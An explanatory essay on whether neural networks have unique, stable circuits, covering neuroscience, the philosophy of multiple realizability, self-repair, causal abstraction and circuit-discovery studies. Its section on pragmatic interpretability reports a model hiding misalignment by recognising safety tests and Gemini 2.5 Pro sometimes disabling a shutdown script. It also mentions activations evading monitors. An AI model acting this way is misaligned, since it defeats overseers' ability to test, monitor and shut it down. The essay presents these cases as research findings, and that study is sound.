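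A brain area that receives signals from drifting neurons can sometimes keep using them in the same way. Suppose it adds up the activity of two neurons and triggers a left turn when the total is above 3. If the activities change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the total is still 4 and the mouse still turns left. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) describes theories in which most drift is harmless in this way. The receiving area might also adjust to the drift. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in mouse cortex happens partly in abrupt jumps by a few cells at a time, which are easier to correct for than small changes in all of them.

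On this account, stability lies in a pattern of activity across the population rather than in the role of any one neuron. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, looked for such a pattern in six monkeys that repeated the same reaching movements for up to two years. They extracted the 8 to 15 strongest patterns of joint activity from around a hundred neurons at a time, and used a linear map to align one day's patterns with another's. In one monkey's motor cortex, activity from different days had a similarity of 0.38 without alignment and 0.93 with it, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two sets of trials from a single day. The alignment worked much less well on artificial data that the researchers had distorted non-linearly, so the method does not automatically produce a close match.

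But much of the change in these recordings came from the electrodes picking up different neurons over time, so the monkeys' neurons may have kept their roles. Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, tested this by recording continuously from single neurons in rats' motor cortex and striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. The activity of single neurons stayed stable over several weeks of well-practised movements, and slight changes in behaviour could explain the little drift there was. So when behaviour is constant, the activity of single neurons changes in some brain areas but stays stable in others.

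### Inferring parts from damage

Biologists often try to find out what a part does by destroying it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a device that engineers already understood, a 1970s processor that ran early Atari games. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and removed them one at a time, checking whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games.

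Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of the addition of two binary digits, which all sorts of programs can use. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed, out of the three games tested, is therefore not a "Donkey Kong transistor", though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that it was. Which transistors a game needs depends on the operations it performs, so the results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

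The chip has a single, fixed organisation, so it is not an example of one behaviour with many mechanisms. The engineers' description of it in terms of registers and adders is the kind of account that supporters of the first position hope to give of neural networks. Damaging parts of the chip failed to reveal what those parts do. Jonas and Kording thought the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. It is hard to limit an animal to one operation, but interpretability researchers can choose very narrow tasks for a language model.

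Degeneracy can cause the opposite mistake. If an experimenter removes one part and another takes over, the first seems to have had no role.

### Multiple realizability and its critics

In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) that, if this were true of pain, every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, would have to be in the same kind of physical state, despite their very different brains. Putnam thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Different physical states could then play the same role, a thesis known as multiple realizability.

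Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. People have paid with coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shell beads, and physics has no single category that covers all of these. Fodor concluded that a science can have real laws about categories that don't match anything uniform at a lower level. If this holds for neural networks, a behaviour can be regular without a matching regularity among the network's parts.

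Jaegwon Kim thought that this view limited how far scientists could generalise. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample that a geologist has tested is jadeite, the tests are no evidence about nephrite. Similarly, if human pain and octopus pain have nothing physical in common, findings about one are no guide to the other. Scientists would have to study the two separately, and could explain each by its own physical mechanism. Kim's argument casts doubt on Fodor's general laws, but it does not show that pain has only one mechanism. Applied to neural networks, it would mean that researchers had to study each network from scratch, as Olah and colleagues feared they might have to if universality failed.

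Other critics doubt that multiple realization is common. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species, partly by what the areas do. Findings about vision in macaques help explain vision in humans, which would be surprising if the two species saw by unrelated means. Bechtel and Mundale suspected that philosophers had been comparing functions more loosely than brains. A hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same state only if hunger is described loosely, for example as a state that makes an animal look for food. Anyone who describes their brains in enough detail to tell them apart should describe their hunger in equal detail, and then the hunger differs too.

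Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro developed this objection in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They accept that multiple realization happens but think it is much rarer than philosophers had assumed, because a difference in structure counts only if it changes how the thing does its job. In Shapiro's example, two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, do not count as multiple realization, because both metals contribute the same thing, rigidity. A corkscrew with two side levers and a waiter's corkscrew, which levers against the rim of the bottle, are better candidates because they pull out the cork in different ways.

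By this standard, two networks that differ only in the order and scaling of their neurons do not realize a behaviour in two ways. The lobster circuits are harder to classify. Even when Prinz and colleagues tightened their description of the rhythm to a 10 per cent match on 15 features, most synapse strengths still varied freely, so the variety did not come from a loose description of the function. But all the circuits consist of a bursting pacemaker and two other cells that inhibit one another. One explanation may therefore be enough to show why the cells take turns in every circuit, while predicting what will happen if a drug blocks one synapse requires the settings of the individual circuit.

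### Self-repair in language models

The closest counterpart in language models came from damage experiments. *The Hydra Effect* used a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The Google DeepMind researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the score the model converts into a probability.

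The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's contribution is removed and later layers react. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose information they might have used. The reaction was strongest when the removed contribution came from a middle layer. Later layers then restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had added 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

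Some of this compensation came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the MLP blocks accounted for almost all of it. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training so that a network learns to work without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such compensation.

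*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports experiments that removed single attention heads, instead of whole layers, from several families of models running on ordinary text. Many later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. For the same head, the model could recover almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

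Part of the recovery came from normalisation rather than from another component taking over. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the stream is (4, 3), which has length 5, and the answer's score is the first number after division, 4/5 = 0.8. If a head that had contributed (1, 0) is removed, the stream becomes (3, 3). Dividing by 5 would give a score of 0.6, but the new length is about 4.24, so the score is 0.71. Dividing by the smaller number has reversed more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda gave a rough estimate that, in real models, this step made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

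They traced another part to neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write, an effect of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

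Such cancellation also happens in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average between neighbours was about −0.2, so each layer, on average, partly reversed the one before it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The pattern was missing early in training and developed later. If such a model loses a layer, it also loses some of the next layer's correction, which can look like self-repair. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 also repairs itself but does not show the pattern.

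Some heads in GPT-2 seem to be real alternatives to one another. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" into the prediction. If an experimenter removes them, heads in later layers copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda report that these "backup" heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is damaged. They suggest that several heads can do the job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that stops the others. In informal observations, however, they did not notice any self-repair of induction heads or of the heads that record the preceding token. This suggests that some functions have several possible mechanisms in a network while others have only one.

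### Whether self-repair limits explanation by parts

Some AI safety researchers argue that self-repair amounts to multiple realizability in neural networks. They say mechanistic interpretability assumes that researchers can predict a model's behaviour from its causal parts. If the model can produce the same behaviour through other layers, then knowing, watching or disabling particular parts gives little assurance about what it will do. They also cite evidence that a model's activations can change enough to escape monitoring while its behaviour stays the same. They expect the problem to get worse as models grow, and doubt that better tools will solve it.

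One reply is that self-repair can itself be explained in terms of a model's parts. Researchers found it by measuring each layer's contribution before and after damage, and traced some of it to particular heads, neurons and the normalisation step. Similarly, an engineer who cut a hospital's mains power and saw the lights stay on might wrongly conclude that the mains did nothing, but could correct the mistake by examining both the mains and the backup generator.

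Rushing and Nanda also point out that circuit research only requires knowing which components matter, and a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head has a hundred times the effect of a typical head, and self-repair hides 70 per cent of it, the remaining effect is still 30 times as large as the typical one. This argument does not apply when repair is complete, as it can be on narrow tasks, or when repair varies so much between components that borderline ones are misclassified.

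The analogy with octopuses and humans is also weaker than it looks. Much of the measured repair is a by-product of cancellation and normalisation. Ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, and its response to such a state is poor evidence of a second mechanism used in normal operation. The behaviour is not quite the same afterwards either, since about 30 per cent of the lost logit is not recovered. Many of these cases would count as one mechanism working less well if described at the level of detail that Bechtel and Mundale recommend.

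The backup heads are the main exception, and they justify part of the argument. If removing a component changes nothing, an experimenter can't conclude that the component did nothing in the intact model, and disabling one route to a behaviour doesn't rule out others. But whether a list of parts can explain a model's everyday behaviour depends on how often the intact model switches mechanisms on ordinary inputs, which removing components does not measure.

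## The view that stability exists only at some levels of description

One short explanation of the rhythm may fit all the lobster circuits, although their synapses differ widely. People who hold the third position expect the same of trained networks. They think the parts may vary while a coarser description stays fixed, and that this description is a fact about the system in its own right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons, circuits or whole populations, as a hypothesis, and to try another level if the first proves unstable. It cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same through training while the components that carried it out changed, and another in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features but similar subspaces.

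A sceptic can reply that any description becomes stable if it is vague enough. "It adds" is true of both the program with the table and the program that carries digits. So anyone who holds the third position needs a way to distinguish facts about a system from convenient summaries of it.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found it. One of his examples is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones, with some dots changed at random. A list of all the dots takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, a shorter description can state the rule and give the positions of the nine exceptions, which takes about 10 bits each. If half are wrong, stating the rule saves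 nothing and the pattern no longer exists. A pattern can therefore be real without being perfect. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in people's behaviour.

The main objection is that a short description may be useful to an observer without identifying anything that causes the system's behaviour. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there might be no fact about which was right. Critics replied that he had explained why patterns are useful but not why they are real. The same objection applies to the lookup table. Addition passes Dennett's test as a pattern in the outputs because "it adds" summarises 10,000 entries in two words, but nothing inside the table performs addition.

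In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross also required a real pattern to support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet. The table fails this test at 136 + 59. But successful predictions about outputs would not show which internal states matter, or why systems with different parts should share a pattern.

### When details stop mattering

Physicists can explain this for some systems. They call it universality, which is different from the hypothesis of that name about neural networks. A liquid is denser than its vapour, but the difference shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at a critical temperature, about 17°C for xenon and 374°C for water. Near that point, the difference is proportional to the gap between the current and critical temperatures, raised to a power of about 0.33, so it roughly halves when the gap shrinks to an eighth. The same power applies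 to both fluids and to the way some magnets lose their magnetisation when heated.

In the 1970s, physicists explained this with a method called the renormalisation group. They divide a system into small blocks, replace each block with an average, work out how the blocks interact, and repeat. Most details of the molecules matter less at each step. Very different substances end up with the same description, which depends only on a few properties such as the number of dimensions.

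Robert Batterman argued in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000) that multiple realizability needs an explanation of why differences in the parts don't affect the shared behaviour. Kim had compared pain to jade, a name for two minerals, where tests on one are no evidence about the other. But measurements on xenon are evidence about magnets, because physicists can show that the differences between their parts don't affect the exponent of the power law both follow near the critical point. This has to be shown separately for each behaviour, and the critical temperature itself does depend on the molecules. For a neural network, researchers would have to show which details don't affect the behaviour they want to explain.

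Sloppy models are a more general example. In a sloppy model, a few combinations of parameters largely fix the behaviour, and the other combinations hardly affect it. Suppose that two pipes fill a tank at *a* and *b* litres a minute, and an observer who can see only the water level finds that it rises by 10 litres a minute. The squared error of a guess is

(a + b − 10)².

The guess *a* = 3 and *b* = 7 has no error. Raising both numbers by 1 gives an error of 4, but raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1 still gives no error. So the observer knows the sum exactly but almost nothing about either pipe. In most sloppy models, the error in the unimportant directions is tiny rather than zero.

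In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of biological processes and found that all were sloppy, meaning that their behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and only weakly on the rest. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) then connected sloppiness to physics in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. In a model of diffusing particles and a model of a magnet, they found that most microscopic parameters lost their influence when the systems were observed only at a coarse scale.

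But sloppiness depends on what an experimenter measures and changes. If someone closes the first pipe, the tank fills at 7 litres a minute if the flows were 3 and 7, but at 1 litre a minute if they were 9 and 1. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) showed that no single simulated experiment could accurately determine all the parameters of a model of growth-factor signalling, but a set of five could, using different doses and changes to gene activity. So anyone who claims that a coarse description is stable must specify which interventions it holds under.

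### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network and an algorithm as two causal models, each with variables and rules for how they affect one another. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to groups of the network's variables and the two models respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger and colleagues compare this to describing the weather or an economy with a few large-scale variables, but point out that researchers can measure and change every small-scale variable in a neural network exactly.

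*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

In a simplified version of their network, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and four hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The network outputs 0 (yes) if the first two neurons have the same total as the last two, and 1 (no) otherwise.

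To test the match, a researcher first maps network states to the algorithm's variables. Here, the first two neurons stand for the first pair, which counts as "same" if both neurons are at 0 and "different" if one is at 1. The last two neurons stand for the second pair in the same way. The researcher then runs the network and the algorithm on two inputs, repeats the first run with the value for the first pair copied from the second run, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner consider "interchange intervention" the most neutral name for this copying step, also known as patching.

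| | Algorithm | Network's hidden neurons | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, input 1, 1, 0, 1 | same, different: no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (no) |
| Second run, input 0, 1, 0, 0 | different, same: no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| First run, with the first pair from the second run | different, different: yes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

Both original runs end in "no", but the algorithm correctly predicts that the combination will end in "yes". The result would be the same if the first two neurons were at 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, since both states count as "different". *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires states with the same label to lead to the same abstract result after an intervention, even if their details differ.

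The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. The condition covers only interventions that have a translation. If someone sets the first neuron to 0.5, the pair is neither "same" nor "different", so the algorithm can't be used to predict the result. This is a limitation of the third position, since an accurate coarse description may not help predict what happens when a single part is damaged.

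In practice, the match between network and algorithm is rarely perfect. Researchers measure it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the two give the same output. If they agree after 930 of 1,000 interventions, the IIA is 93 per cent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an algorithm with an IIA of 100 per cent an exact abstraction, and one with a lower score an approximate abstraction.

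The score depends on which swaps researchers try, and the theory includes no rule for choosing them. An average score can also hide that an algorithm fits some inputs perfectly and others badly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore describes a search for groups of inputs among which every swap succeeds.

The variables of a trained network seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on the task with two pairs. Researchers could not match the algorithm to any sets of neurons in this network, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space to use combinations of neurons as the units. For example, a network might store one variable in the sum of two activations and another in their difference. If the activations are 5 and 1 in one run and 2 and 2 in another, copying either neuron's activation from the second run into the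 first changes both variables. But the researcher can keep the difference of 4 from the first run, take the sum of 4 from the second, and convert back to activations of 4 and 0.

Researchers usually find such combinations by training a map until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This method can find variables spread over many neurons, but the map's success might come from its training rather than from the network.

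### The triviality objection

Philosophers had a similar worry about the idea that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's. In the 1990s, John Searle suggested that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program. Many philosophers thought adding a causal condition would rule out such cases.

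Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that finding an algorithm to be an abstraction of a network does not by itself establish that the network has stable organisation at that level. They proved that, if there is no limit on the maps between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task and meets some mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables. The theorem covers the kind of intervention researchers use in practice, which replaces values in one run with values from runs on other inputs.

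Roughly, this is possible because the activations still contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use that information to identify the inputs involved in a swap, compute the answer the algorithm requires, and produce activations that lead to it.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used the task in which a language model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary, and an algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA reached 100 per cent even on language models with random weights. The researchers could also match the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. On the task with two pairs, linear maps worked less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. This difference, which might seem to show where the network stores the variables,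 disappeared with non-linear maps.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of limited size to compare algorithms across models. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support to this restriction. As their largest language model learned the task, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

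Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in a sequence as a magnitude. No linear map can separate the two, so a failed search with linear maps does not prove that the algorithm is absent. When they wrote in 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

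Another approach is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If a method finds an algorithm in a random network, a similar result in a trained one is not evidence that training put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison for interpretability methods in general, along with limits on which explanations count. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

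Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, under which a network may implement very many algorithms, but they deny that all of these explain its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations, and can tell up from down, the child should also solve it with arrows. A map that depends on details of the original inputs gives no reason to expect this.

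Sutter and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this condition can rule out bad maps. Their trained maps worked on new sentences with names that had appeared in training, but failed when the names were new. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers to altered questions, such as a question about whether a price lies between two limits, with the price given in Turkish lira. Testing maps on new kinds of input seems the best of these replies, because researchers do not need to know in advance how a network stores information. They must still decide which inputs a good explanation should cover.

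### Choosing a description for a purpose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right description of a network depends on what researchers want to know. It rejects the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. A neuroscientist who studies a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while a colleague who studies ion channels treats it as a mechanism to explain, and neither level is more real. This view, called explanatory pluralism, allows several overlapping models of one system. Researchers should choose between them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If one setting of a sparse autoencoder produces a few broad features and another produces many narrow ones, it may be a mistake to ask which set is correct.

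Pluralists give up hope of a single catalogue of parts, such as Olah and colleagues' periodic table, but they can still reject explanations. The table and helix accounts of addition may both be acceptable if they lead to the same predictions, but if they predict different answers after the same patch, at least one is wrong about that intervention.

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, saying in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work, after disappointing progress by its own members and others. It listed self-repair as one of the obstacles. The team now judges methods by their results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that stand in for the problems of future ones.

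The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had dropped to zero, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

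In another case, the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

Researchers who take the pragmatic stance have less reason to expect a method to keep working. If they do not know why a direction suppresses test recognition, they will find it harder to predict whether the same technique will work on the next model. The team acknowledges that proxies can mislead and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie.

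Critics also worry that discoveries will be lost. One reader, commenting on the version posted on the AI Alignment Forum, asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods must compete with simpler techniques that ignore a model's insides, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, even if it adds little understanding. The team replied that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and that some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already prefer it.

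If a hypothesis about a model leads to a successful prediction, the team also counts that as a result on a proxy task. So research on causal abstraction can meet the pragmatic standard too, if researchers can use the algorithm they find to predict what a model will do on new inputs.

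## Does one network have a single circuit for a behaviour?

Interpretability papers often refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if each network had only one. Nobody can check this directly in a large model because it has too many subsets of components to test, but researchers can test nearly all the subsets in a very small network.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The aim was to test whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability would single out one explanation of how the network does this. An explanation had to include an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and a place in the network for each gate.

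They first worked from circuits to algorithms. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see how one circuit can have two interpretations:

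y = 3 · ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(2a + 2b − 1).

| Inputs a and b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. A researcher could say that the first neuron stands for OR, counting any value of 1 or more as "true", and that the second stands for AND, counting only 3 as "true". The researcher could also say the reverse, that the first neuron stands for AND, counting only 2 as "true", and that the second stands for OR, counting any value of 1 or more as "true". Both interpretations give the right output for every input.

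Patching can decide between these two interpretations. Suppose the researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but sets the first neuron to 0, its value when both inputs are 0. If that neuron stands for OR, the output should change to 0. If it stands for AND, which is already false for these inputs, the output should stay at 1. The network returns −2, which is closer to 0, so the OR interpretation predicts the output better.

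Méloux and colleagues found that interchange interventions left more than one candidate circuit in their network. They started with two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and looked for neurons that matched each formula's gates under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The researchers repeated the experiment with simple logic gates and hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. These counts are partly a product of the method, which doesn't exclude circuits that only add an idle connection to another circuit. But the counts omit some explanations, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save computing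 time.

Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations. The number fell as gates were added, up to four, with no clear change beyond that. Using the same neurons for many tasks may leave less room for alternatives, which is some reason to expect fewer explanations per neuron in language models. But language models are also vastly wider, which may allow more explanations overall.

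Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem might not occur there, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about what happens at larger scales.

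### Searching for circuits in language models

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has more than 30,000 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks, so researchers rely on automated searches to find circuits. One common method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the connection's signal with the one from an altered prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set amount. Faster methods estimate the importance of all connections at once.

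Circuit searches usually return a single circuit, but that is not evidence that the model has only one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages each connection's score over all the example prompts. If a model handled half of the prompts one way and half another, the procedure would not reveal it.

A reliable search should at least find much the same circuit when a researcher swaps the prompts for others of the same kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* describes searches in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters each, using 100 random resamplings of the prompts and paraphrases. Nearly every kind of change produced very different circuits. Better estimates of each connection's importance would only partly help. In GPT-2, even the exact effect of a connection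 varied widely between prompts for the same task. If a connection matters for only one prompt in twenty, a random sample of twenty prompts will miss it more than a third of the time.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that even trivial changes affected which circuits a search found. They used the task in which GPT-2 has to predict that John gave the drink to Mary. Replacing the names in the prompts, which leaves the task the same, led one search method to different circuits. ACDC's results depended on the arbitrary order in which it tested the attention heads within a layer. Only 174 of the 608 connections it selected appeared in every circuit.

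### Two circuits with 4 per cent in common

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that differed as much as possible. Their method looks for a small set of connections that can do the task when all others are set to zero, and it penalises any connection that an earlier circuit used. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Both produced the right name every time. In 20 such searches, the method selected 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit.

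Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. They distinguish this from self-repair, where a backup takes over only after damage. If they are right, their finding is the strongest evidence from language models for the second position.

But other results suggest that the circuits shared an important part. The 11 shared connections were enough to give the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Three of them, forming a path from the input through one MLP block and one attention head to the output, gave the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31 per cent.

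The researchers did find good circuits that avoided all three connections, but only after they separated the prompts by the order of the names. In one group, which includes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is the first name in the sentence, and in the other group it is the second. A circuit for only one group may perform a simpler task, because it could score perfectly by always picking the name in that position, without identifying who gave the drink.

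Another result is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the model kept 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections, but its accuracy fell to 46 per cent, no better than guessing. If the second circuit did the task independently, the model should still have chosen the right name. Either the second circuit needs the connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

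The variety also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. With a third search method, the least similar circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when they only had to favour the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Bechtel and Mundale objected that philosophers found multiple realization by describing functions too loosely, and the same objection applies to a test with only two possible answers.

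### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues examined whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model three times with words from each of four frequency ranges, and three times with a mixture. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches with words from the same frequency range. Circuits for different ranges overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same range, which might suggest that the models copied rare and common words in different ways.

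To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that had appeared in only one, such as the search with rare words. If these extra connections were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Instead, connections found under one condition helped 81 to 97 per cent as much under the others. In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. Every model except the smallest then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

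The core that recovered 99 per cent of the circuits' performance consisted of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. Those that appeared in all five recovered much less, only 14 per cent in the largest model. One would expect this if some steps can use any of several connections. If two connections carry the same signal and either is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the other makes up for the loss, and then has to keep the second. A slight change in the prompts can alter which one ACDC keeps, even though the model works exactly as before.

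The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

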